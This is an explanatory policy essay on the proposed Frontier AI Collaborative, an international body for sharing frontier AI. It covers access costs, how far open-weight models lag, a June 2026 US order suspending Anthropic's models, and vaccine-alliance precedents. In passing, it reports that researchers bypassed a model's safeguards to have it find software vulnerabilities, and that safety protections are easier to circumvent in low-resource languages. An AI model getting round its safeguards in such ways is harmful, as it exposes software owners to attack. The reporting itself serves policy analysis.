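# The Frontier AI Collaborative: a proposal for international access to advanced AI

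## What is the Frontier AI Collaborative, and how would it work?

The Frontier AI Collaborative is a proposed international body that would help countries obtain and use frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Governments and private organisations would fund and govern it together as a public-private partnership. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed it in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023) as one of four possible institutions for governing AI across borders, but no such body exists.

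The paper has eleven authors, five of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, the companies most likely to supply the Collaborative. Google DeepMind employed Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe. OpenAI employed Miles Brundage, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also an independent contractor there. The other six, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, held posts at Oxford, Montréal, Columbia, Harvard and Stanford.

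Sharing frontier AI is an issue because so few can afford to develop it. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimated that the leading training run of 2025, for the model Grok-4, cost about $480 million. They projected that a leading run would cost $6.6 billion by 2028, assuming costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, and that the computer cluster used for training would rise in cost from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These figures cover one run and one cluster, and leading companies may pay for several in a year. They also warn that their method for estimating costs has significant limitations. It is clearer that computing capacity is concentrated in a few places, since by their count the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%.

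### One institution of four

Ho and colleagues first listed eight functions that someone might need to perform internationally, from safety research to controlling inputs such as chips. They marked each function "yes", "maybe" or "no" against each of four goals, then grouped the functions into institutions.

A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to establish a scientific position on AI's opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. An AI Safety Project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to work together on technical safety.

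The Collaborative takes the two functions that remain, with these entries:

| Goal | Develop frontier AI | Distribute and enable access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading beneficial technology | Maybe | Yes |
| Harmonizing regulation | No | No |
| Ensuring safe development and use | Maybe | Maybe |
| Managing geopolitical risk factors | Maybe | Maybe |

Only one of the table's eight entries is a "yes", and it is for distributing AI. Building AI gets a "maybe" at most. The entries are Ho and colleagues' judgements, made without a scoring method, but they help clarify an ambiguity in the text. Ho and colleagues describe a body that "develops and distributes" cutting-edge AI in the introduction, but one that "acquires and distributes" it in the conclusion. The table suggests that distributing AI is the core of the proposal and building it is optional.

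### Two objectives

Spreading beneficial technology means bringing the benefits of cutting-edge AI to groups its developers would otherwise serve badly. Ho and colleagues suppose private companies may leave out some languages and values, charge more than poorer users can pay, and refuse the deep model access that some useful applications need.

Legitimate international access means putting control of powerful AI in the hands of a broad coalition of states. Ho and colleagues call this aim more speculative and suggest several uses for the coalition. It could offer membership as a reward to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with good technology of its own might lower the stakes of an AI race, since falling behind would matter less. Its experts could study dangerous capabilities early, and its members could use the models to repair weaknesses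 in critical infrastructure or detect disinformation campaigns.

The two aims require different levels of AI capability. A health service that wants a reliable assistant in a local language may do very well with a modest model, but a coalition that hopes to steady relations between great powers needs one close to the best in the world, with the expense and danger that involves.

### What the body would do

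The Collaborative would first pool money from its member states and from international development programmes. It would work with local businesses, charities and the governments of the receiving countries to find out what people need and what obstacles they face. It would then obtain suitable AI, mostly by working with frontier AI companies, and set prices that poorer users could afford.

Ho and colleagues expect the next step, helping countries use the technology, to be the hardest. A country with access to a model can still get little from it if it lacks the necessary skills, infrastructure, data and local businesses, which development specialists together call absorptive capacity. The Collaborative would therefore have to pay for education and infrastructure and support local firms, or find partners who do. Ho and colleagues expect the cost to be substantial. They also expect the Collaborative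 to do some safety research of its own, and hope it could pool safety specialists, who were very scarce in 2023.

A country could receive AI through API access or as model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. With API access, people use the model through its provider's servers and never hold a copy. This lets the provider monitor and limit use, but also switch the service off. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model themselves.

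### Buying, funding or building

Ho and colleagues write that the Collaborative could get its AI by contracting with companies for access, funding them to develop suitable systems, or building models itself.

Contracting is the cheapest way to begin, because the Collaborative would pay only for what its users consume, while the company covers the development costs. It would also make the Collaborative most dependent on others. Abecassis and colleagues warn that foreign providers can restrict, degrade or end a service, and that the values a model's designers choose carry over into every application built on it. The Collaborative could decide whom to serve and at what price, but it would have little control over the model. It might try to license the weights and run them on its own machines, but companies that limit even API access for fear of imitation would presumably demand a lot in return,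 if they agreed at all.

Funding costs more but gives the Collaborative a say in the specification. For instance, it could pay for better performance in neglected languages. It could also follow the vaccine alliance Gavi and use an advance market commitment, in which donors pledge, before a product exists, to subsidise purchases of it if it meets a set standard. The company would still own the underlying technology, and users would still rely on the company for the next version.

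Building a model gives the most control and needs by far the most money up front. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book, and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries that build one together can split that cost ten ways. Each then pays to run its own copies. But staying at the frontier means training a new, more expensive model every year or two.

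Training its own models would not make the Collaborative independent either. Abecassis and colleagues, who favour this approach, concede in a note that adequate computing power in practice means American chips. The Collaborative would rely less on AI companies but more on chip suppliers and the US government, which licenses their exports.

Abecassis and colleagues also consider open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. They acknowledge that these models cost little, but reject them as a basis for national strategy because they trail the best closed models, carry licence restrictions and may no longer be released once governments consider them dangerous. Their estimates of the lag are inconsistent, with more than six months in one passage and three months for certain capabilities in another.

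### Proposals before and after

Ho and colleagues cite Ian Hogarth's 2023 Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, among earlier calls for collaborations to develop cutting-edge AI or widen access to it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) also name Hogarth, by then chair of a British government taskforce on AI, among those calling for international AI bodies.

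Ho and colleagues also cite *A New National Purpose*, a Tony Blair Institute report in which Blair and Hague (2023) urged Britain to develop its own general-purpose AI for public services and to lead multilateral AI research. They were motivated by the worry that Britain would end up stuck behind the United States and China, not by the needs of poorer countries.

The oldest of the three is the Multilateral AI Research Institute, which the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) proposed in *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of its final report. Allies would pool talent and resources at a centre in the United States, with the US government paying the start-up costs and the National Science Foundation as the anchor partner. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, the report dates from March 2021 and the commission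 asked Congress for authorisation and funding. The same chapter also proposed an International Digital Democracy Initiative, which is closer to the Collaborative's purpose. Through it, the allies would coordinate foreign aid to help other countries adopt AI. The commission wanted the initiative partly as an alternative to Chinese infrastructure.

Two later designs focus on building AI. In one of them, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership between the US government, its allies and Western technology companies. The allies would include Britain, some EU states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, but not China. Governments, companies and large investors would share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They would begin with a pilot, pledging in advance to buy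 the next generation of chips and training one model on them, and then decide every year or two whether to go further.

Belfield describes two ways to give member countries access. Users could reach the model through a central API, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, with monitoring to prevent copying. He expects Washington to make the decisions and get the most access, while the other members would be consulted and could always leave. He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, which groups partner countries into tiers that reflect, among other things, what they paid and when they get the aircraft. He mentions countries of the Global South in a footnote, where he leaves open what bargaining power they might have. Belfield ranks his partnership above a purely corporate or purely national project on legitimacy, safety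 and peacefulness, but last of the three on feasibility.

Abecassis and colleagues (29 authors, again including Bengio) leave out the United States as well as China. Members would be "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent, data and computing power but too little to sustain frontier development alone. Each would contribute money, computers, data or staff. The founders would settle the terms of access, but the memo provisionally assumes that members would receive licences, either on equal terms or in proportion to their contributions. Anton Leicht, a sceptic who has come to take such projects more seriously, agrees in *The Moonshot* that governments would have to share the cost, because these countries' capital markets are too shallow.

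The Collaborative would start from a weak position. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Five planned European gigafactories with over 100,000 chips each would improve this position considerably if they open by 2027 as planned, though American companies will also have kept building.

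In both designs, access goes mainly to countries that contribute to the project, while the Collaborative, at least in its development role, would serve countries that cannot. Hausenloy and colleagues want a single international developer and a worldwide ban on advanced AI development by anyone else, but the Collaborative would not have or need a monopoly.

### What the paper leaves open

Ho and colleagues do not decide whether the Collaborative should be a new organisation or grow out of an existing one, and they give no budget. They also do not say how donors, receiving countries and companies would divide the votes. Belfield, writing about his own partnership, discusses consensus, one vote per state, and the practice of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, where larger contributors have more votes. The choice matters because rich donors would control what poorer members receive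 if larger contributors had more votes, but might not pay if each state had one vote.

The proposal says members would have to accept restrictions on the movement of model weights, but it also leaves open who would hold the weights and where. This hardly matters if the Collaborative only buys API access, because the companies keep the weights, but once it builds a model, somebody has to guard it.

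They write that a Collaborative "may indeed be a viable way of spreading AI benefits", but they doubt whether it would compete well with other ways of spending development money, because poorer societies lack much more than access. They are less sure about using it to provide legitimate access to powerful AI. They call its viability for that purpose unclear, and say it depends on whether the body could pursue technology powerful enough to affect international stability while keeping dangerous systems from spreading.

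## Would it give countries anything they cannot already get?

The case for using the Collaborative to spread AI rests on three gaps that Ho and colleagues saw in the market in 2023: poor fit with local languages and values, high prices, and a lack of deep access to models. Since then, companies have cut prices and given a lot of AI away, and developers have released open-weight models that are only months behind the best ones. The Collaborative would have to offer something that people cannot already get from a phone app or a downloaded model.

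### Languages, values and places

There is good evidence that AI works worse in some languages. In November 2026 a UN scientific panel on AI published a brief about what countries need to benefit from the technology. The UN General Assembly established the 40-expert panel in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN innovation network's summary of the brief, reports substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. Users can also bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

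Companies have little commercial reason to close some of these gaps. The language te reo Māori, for example, has almost no commercial market, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for it, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Mozilla also describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and chose cases that support its position, but they show that local groups can fill such gaps without a frontier model.

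According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN panel similarly found that developers can adapt language models at modest cost by combining open models, rented computers and carefully chosen local data. The panel also called data the layer with the highest reuse value and the least investment.

This gap is real, but buying frontier access would be an odd way to close it. The Collaborative could do more by paying native speakers for recordings, texts and test questions, which would remain useful as models changed. Its contracts could then make full payment depend on a model reaching a set score on those tests. Values are harder to write into a contract, since people in one country often disagree about them.

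### Prices

A $20 monthly subscription, long the usual price in the United States, is expensive in much of the world. For 2023, the World Bank classed countries as low-income if their income per head was $1,145 or less, or about $95 a month. In those countries, the subscription would take at least a fifth of average income. In India, where income per head is around $230 a month, it would take about 9%.

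But few Indians need to pay $20. From 4 November 2025, OpenAI offered them a free year of ChatGPT Go, a plan below its standard Plus subscription. Go renews at ₹399 a month, or between $4 and $5 (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). There is also a free tier, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would show advertisements to Indian adults on both the free tier and Go (Prokerala, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*). Subscribers who tried to cancel, complained about the price and named Google's Gemini as their alternative could be offered Go at ₹99 a month for three months (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026).

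Organisations that build services on a model usually pay by the token, a fragment of text typically shorter than a word. In June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for Claude Fable 5, then its best generally available model (Cabili, 2026, *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model*). Mozilla found that an open-weight model scored two points below Fable 5 on a capability index and cost 30% as much.

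The table below applies these prices to two levels of use. In light use, the model reads one million tokens a month and writes 200,000. In heavy use, it reads ten million and writes one million. Agents, which are systems that work through long tasks in many steps, can easily reach the heavy level.

| Monthly use | Cost | Share of average income, India | Share at the low-income ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
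| $20 subscription | $20 | 9% | 21% |
| ChatGPT Go at the Indian price | $4–5 | 2% | 5% |
| Fable 5, light use | $20 | 9% | 21% |
| Open-weight model, light use | $6 | 3% | 6% |
| Fable 5, heavy use | $150 | 65% | 157% |
| Open-weight model, heavy use | $45 | 20% | 47% |

These sums are rough, and they assume that other countries would get India's price for ChatGPT Go, though a company has less reason to offer it in a small market. Average income also overstates what most people have, because incomes are unequal. Text in less common languages often breaks into more tokens than the same text in English, so speakers of those languages pay more for the same sentence.

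Ordinary chat is now cheap enough for many people in India, and its price has fallen without the help of any international body. A donor who subsidised it there might be paying for something that OpenAI and Google would have given away. But in a country at the low-income ceiling, heavy use of Fable 5 would cost more than the average income, and heavy use of the cheaper model would cost almost half of it.

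The Collaborative would have a better case for buying AI for public services. Light use of Fable 5 by 10,000 clinicians would cost a health ministry $2.4 million a year, or $720,000 with the open-weight model. A development fund could pay those amounts, and a buyer acting for many ministries might get a discount.

### Deep access

Ho and colleagues thought companies would restrict access mainly because they feared imitation. By 2026 companies also had reason to restrict access because their best models had become very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

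Anthropic released its strongest model of June 2026 in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Those partners were roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, so most countries presumably had no partner. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, at the US government's request.

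Open-weight models give users much deeper access, since anyone with the weights can adapt the model and study how it behaves. But Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Unusually, a Swiss public consortium has released the weights, data and training code of a national model. The UN panel warned in July 2026 that poorer nations might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly depend on.

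The market has improved least in this area. A Collaborative could vet hospitals, banks and electricity companies in its member countries and vouch for them, so an AI company would not have to check hundreds of unfamiliar organisations itself. But the company and the US government would still have to trust the Collaborative's judgement.

### The redundancy objection

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to widen or speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. The first challenge they list is that such efforts may be redundant. Software spreads more easily than physical goods, and developing countries are growing markets that companies want to enter. By the start of 2025, people in most countries could already use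 ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's open-weight Llama.

The objection that countries can already get advanced AI without the Collaborative has become stronger since it was proposed. Companies now compete for Indian users by offering discounts and a free year of service, and any local business can offer a service using open-weight models without a frontier company's permission. An international body would also be slow. By the time its members had agreed on a budget, chosen a supplier and negotiated a contract, a free open-weight model might be as good as the one they had set out to buy.

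Dennis and colleagues reply that benefit sharing could still spread the benefits of AI faster and more reliably than the market would. How much faster depends on how far free and cheap models lag behind the most advanced ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took each major open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

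The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. There is no obvious trend in the lag at release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot have trained their models on the questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have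 reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, but the Collaborative could not rent those either.

### What is the best model worth?

A lag of a few months could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the frontier premium. This is the gap in usefulness between the best models and the open or cheap alternatives, and it varies by task.

Suppose a health service would gain $1 million a month from a tool that only the best model can run. If an open-weight model can run it four months later, early access is worth at most $4 million, minus whatever the Collaborative paid for that access. If an open-weight model can already run the tool, early access is worth nothing, as is the case for the cassava farmers and for most people who want help with a letter or a school lesson.

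The premium remains when open models catch up, however, because better closed models are available by then. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which open models sharply cut the cost of tasks that AI can already do, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A country that relies on open models is therefore always a few months behind. This lag matters more when progress is fast, and most in work where rivals or attackers already have the newest model.

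The objection that the Collaborative would be redundant is therefore strong if the aim is to spread useful technology, since an open-weight model will often be good enough and the money saved could be spent adapting it to local conditions. The objection is much weaker if the aim is to give a coalition of states powerful AI, because a model three months old might come far too late to defend infrastructure against new kinds of attack.

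### Obstacles beyond access

Ho and colleagues themselves doubted that access was the main problem. Dennis and colleagues point out that people also need computers, mobile coverage and a reliable internet connection before they can use AI at all. They note that in early 2025 AI helped much more with software-intensive work than with manual work, which suggests that places where most people farm or build would gain less. Some of the economic analyses they cite suggest that richer countries could benefit more, or sooner, and pull further ahead.

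The UN panel's brief supports the doubt. The panel finds that access alone does not ensure that a country benefits, and that results also depend on expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and the panel advises them to start from the problem they want to solve. Tools designed for specific tasks have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. The panel is more cautious about frontier models and calls their effect on economy-wide productivity uncertain.

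That evidence favours narrow tools and is less informative about what a general assistant would do for a poor country. An assistant that can explain things in plain speech might make up for some missing skills. If so, wider access would itself build absorptive capacity. But the assistant could not supply electricity, patient records or a clinic stocked with the medicine it recommends.

If the panel is right, the Collaborative should spend most of its money on things other than models. The speed of open-weight releases supports the same conclusion, because buying frontier access gets a country the technology a few months earlier, while a country without data, trained staff or connections might wait years to make use of it.

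### The cut-off of June 2026

Cheap services are only useful while the supplier keeps providing them. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called this unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its other models kept working.

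The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow weakness like this should not lead to the recall of a commercial model. The company later reported that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is correct, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could have got by downloading an open-weight model.

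American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

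The company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

The immediate loss was small. Users went without a three-day-old model for nineteen days and could go back to the one they had used the week before. Open-weight models also caught up fairly soon. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 when its weights came out, less than five months after Fable 5's release. A longer cut-off, or one that also covered older models, would have done far more damage to a hospital or tax office that relied on the models.

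A Collaborative that rented access from Anthropic could not have prevented any of this. The order bound the company regardless of its contracts, and an office in the United States would not have helped, because the order covered foreign nationals there too. Better identity checks might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but they would have shut out most of the people the Collaborative is meant to serve.

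The Collaborative could have reduced the disruption by preparing for it. With contracts in several countries and a tested open-weight model on its own machines, it could have moved essential services across within hours or days. Nobody else could switch off its copy of the model, though the copy would get no updates and would cost money to run. The Collaborative might also have negotiated an exemption. The US government did make exceptions for selected American organisations, and a body with the United States as a member could ask for one in advance. However, the government would have to agree to bind itself, and in June it acted within hours and left its own companies' foreign staff without access.

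### Who already does part of the job?

Companies do the most to spread access, through free plans, regional pricing and programs for selected partners. But they choose which countries get these offers, and they can change the terms when a promotion ends.

Governments and international bodies have mostly only made plans. The UN's scientific panel assesses evidence and does not supply AI. A High-level Advisory Body recommended a Global Fund on AI, and a 2025 UN report to the General Assembly took up the recommendation in setting out ways to finance AI capacity-building. Such a fund would overlap with the Collaborative's work on skills and infrastructure, but it might not buy models. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it presented partly as a way to share AI with developing countries. American officials have also promoted American AI abroad, which Dennis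 and colleagues attribute to a wish to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. A country that accepts help from either power gets access but may become more dependent on that power.

None of these options gives a poor country's public services a buyer that can pay for heavy use, negotiate with several suppliers and keep a substitute running if one withdraws. Acting as that buyer is a much smaller job than developing frontier AI, and a Global Fund on AI could do much of it if governments funded it.

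## What do Gavi and the other models show?

Gavi already does for vaccines much of what a buyer of AI for poor countries would have to do. Ho and colleagues name it as a model for the Collaborative, along with the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. They also point to two bodies for controlling dangerous technology, the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 but nobody ever set up. They give the four only a sentence and two footnotes, and don't discuss how well they worked.

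### How Gavi buys vaccines

Gavi says complex new vaccines could once take up to 15 years to reach poorer countries. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft by the Brazilian technology institute ITS Rio, attributes part of the delay to how these countries bought vaccines. They bargained alone, often with little expertise, and only a few manufacturers could supply them. International agencies, governments and foundations launched Gavi in 2000 to improve these countries' bargaining position.

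Gavi pools demand from dozens of countries, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys the vaccines. A manufacturer that can count on large orders for years can build a bigger factory and accept a lower price. In November 2025 the two agreed a malaria vaccine price that should save up to $90 million, enough for 30 million more doses, according to UNICEF USA's *Gavi and UNICEF announce equitable pricing deal for malaria vaccine* (2025). Gavi has this bargaining power because it helps vaccinate more than half the world's children, whereas the Collaborative would start as a small customer.

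Countries pay part of the cost, and their share rises with national income. The poorest pay $0.20 a dose, while those about to leave the scheme pay nearly the full price. *How Gavi 6.0 Can Take a Bigger Leap*, from the think tank Center for Global Development, points out that this arrangement gives governments a reason to keep every vaccine partly dependent on donors, because a country that pays entirely for any one vaccine gives up a subsidy.

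Gavi can also spend money before donors provide it. Governments sign pledges to pay over many years, and a separate finance facility sells bonds backed by those pledges, then repays the bondholders with the governments' payments. This suits vaccines well, because a child vaccinated now benefits for years.

Gavi's board has 28 members: 18 representatives, nine independent experts and the chief executive. Donor governments and recipient governments have five seats each, and vaccine manufacturers have two. The proposal leaves open how donors, recipients and companies would share power in the Collaborative, and a similar board would be one option.

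Gavi's *Annual progress report 2025* credits the alliance with 1.3 billion children immunised and 23 million lives saved. It still struggles to raise money. Donors pledged just over $9 billion for 2026 to 2030, against a budget of $11.9 billion, after the Trump administration said it would stop contributing. In July 2026 the US agreed to release $600 million that Congress had approved. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *USA frigir midler til vaksinealliansen Gavi umiddelbart*, the US government expects to regain its board seat and will not let Gavi pass the money to the World Health Organization (WHO). A Collaborative with far fewer achievements would presumably find it at least as hard to keep donors.

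### The pneumococcal commitment

Ho and colleagues single out Gavi's use of advance market commitments. The first was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. WHO estimated in 2007 that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. A vaccine had been on sale in rich countries since 2000, but poor countries could not afford it, and it did not protect against some of the strains common there.

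Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the scheme opened in 2009. According to Gavi, a manufacturer promised to supply a share of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it got the same share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 for each of its early doses.

Pfizer and GSK each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target, which entitled each company to $225 million. That sum covers the extra $3.50 a dose on about 64 million doses, so a company would receive $7.00 a dose for those and at most $3.50 a dose for the remaining 236 million. The average price over the whole contract is about $4.25 a dose.

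Tying the subsidy to promised capacity was important because, under a flat subsidy per dose, a single supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*).

By the end of 2019, countries had used Gavi's support to immunise more than 215 million children against pneumococcus. The lowest price had fallen to $2.90, and in 2020 the Serum Institute of India began to offer a vaccine at $2.00. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, but nobody knows how many of the children would have got it without the commitment.

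The best evidence on the commitment's effect comes from a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. If the commitment caused the whole difference, it reached 67 million extra infants, but a comparison with only one vaccine is weak support for that assumption. Gavi's final evaluation, written by consultants, compared the pneumococcal vaccine with three others and also concluded that the commitment probably raised coverage, though it added that demand might have been high anyway.

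The evaluators found no evidence that the fund sped up research, although it did encourage multi-dose vials, which are cheaper to supply. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, reach the same view but suggest the fund may have been too small. They note that the United States ordered $29.2 billion of Covid-19 vaccines in advance and got them very quickly, though demand was obvious and it also paid for research.

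The fiercest dispute is about who got the money. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, calculates in *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund, went to Pfizer and GSK. The Serum Institute got $75 million. MSF argues that the designers knew too little about production costs to negotiate well and did nothing to help manufacturers in developing countries acquire the technology.

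Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much, since children die if the companies refuse. On their figures, $3.50 is a better offer than $2 if there is even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price, though they say the exact threshold depends on what else the savings could buy. They helped design the scheme, so they are not neutral, but they concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less. It seems likely that donors overpaid but that the programme was still worth having.

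It also failed to prevent shortages. According to MSF, supply fell up to 29 million doses short between 2012 and 2014, and 23 countries had to delay their programmes. MSF blames early forecasts that were too low, but the final evaluators found that forecasts were generally too optimistic, which made manufacturers trust them less. A buyer of AI would find demand even harder to predict because it would have less data on past use.

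### What would a commitment for AI look like?

Donors could promise to subsidise a speech-to-text service for a language that has millions of speakers but few paying customers, and for which no company has built good speech recognition. Clinics, courts and broadcasters would use the service. The figures below are invented to show how the terms would fit together.

| Term | Pneumococcal vaccine | Speech service |
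|---|---|---|
| Donors' pledge | $1.5 billion | $6 million |
| Target supply | 200 million doses a year | 20 million hours of speech a year |
| Price ceiling | $3.50 a dose for ten years | $0.10 an hour for three years |
| Extra payment | $3.50 on about the first fifth of doses | $0.30 on the first third of hours |
| Quality test | An independent committee checks the vaccine against a set profile | Independent testers measure errors on unpublished recordings in several dialects |

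A company that promised half the capacity would be entitled to $3 million. It would get nothing unless its service passed the test and people used it. Clinics would pay the $0.10 themselves, which would help show that they wanted the service.

Fraud would be easier than with vaccines. A supplier and a friendly customer could run the same recording through the system a million times and split $300,000 of donors' money. The Collaborative would have to audit usage, or pay only for usage by customers it had checked.

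The target could also go out of date. If a free open-weight model passed the test a month after the contract was signed, donors would be paying for something anyone could download. They could avoid this by requiring the winner to beat the best free model by a set margin on the day of the award.

The vaccine commitment worked best at getting companies to expand production, but a speech model small enough to run on a phone needs recordings and development work rather than factories, and the evidence that commitments speed up development is weak. For such a model, donors might do better to pay for the recordings directly and then offer a prize for the finished weights, on condition that anyone may copy them. A commitment makes more sense for a large model that runs on servers, because somebody has to pay for the server capacity.

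### COVAX and the problem of scarcity

Covid-19 tested the Gavi approach when every country wanted the same product at once. Gavi ran the COVAX scheme with WHO, UNICEF and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development. In June 2020, Gavi launched the scheme's fund for poorer countries with $567 million of an initial $2 billion target (Worley, 2020, *Gavi launches tool to 'ensure equitable access' to coronavirus vaccine*). Gavi also invited rich countries to buy through COVAX, so all participants could share the risk that some vaccines would fail.

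COVAX planned to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered about 957 million. It came closer to its target for the 92 poorer countries, which received 833 million of a planned 950 million doses. But Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023) point out in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* that most of these doses arrived late in the year. The delay had dire consequences for countries that had little other supply.

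Rich countries got doses first because they made their own deals with manufacturers. COVAX's designers had expected some of this, but not on such a scale. COVAX also had little cash in 2020, though Cooper and colleagues are unsure whether more money would have brought the doses sooner. Then India stopped exporting vaccines in March 2021, as infections surged there. Nearly three-quarters of COVAX's initial supply came from one Indian company, and the ban left the scheme 90 million doses short, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*.

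Even so, COVAX supplied 74% of the vaccine doses that low-income countries received, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). But by 2022 there were more doses than countries wanted, and COVAX was renegotiating orders it no longer needed.

AI companies could face a similar choice if computing power ran short, and they would have a financial incentive to serve their best-paying customers first. Their governments could also cut off foreign customers, as India did with vaccines and the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

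RTI International concludes that any future scheme should assume rich countries will buy elsewhere. A review reported in Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was 'Too Ambitious'* suggests focusing on a smaller group of the poorest countries. For the Collaborative, that would mean reserving computing power early, in more than one country, and not counting on large orders from rich members to bring prices down.

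### The Global Fund and country-led grants

The Global Fund has given grants to fight AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria since 2002, and applicants largely decide what to ask for. In each country, a committee of officials, charities and people affected by the diseases draws up a proposal, which a panel of outside experts reviews. The fund has no offices in the countries it supports, so local organisations carry out the work.

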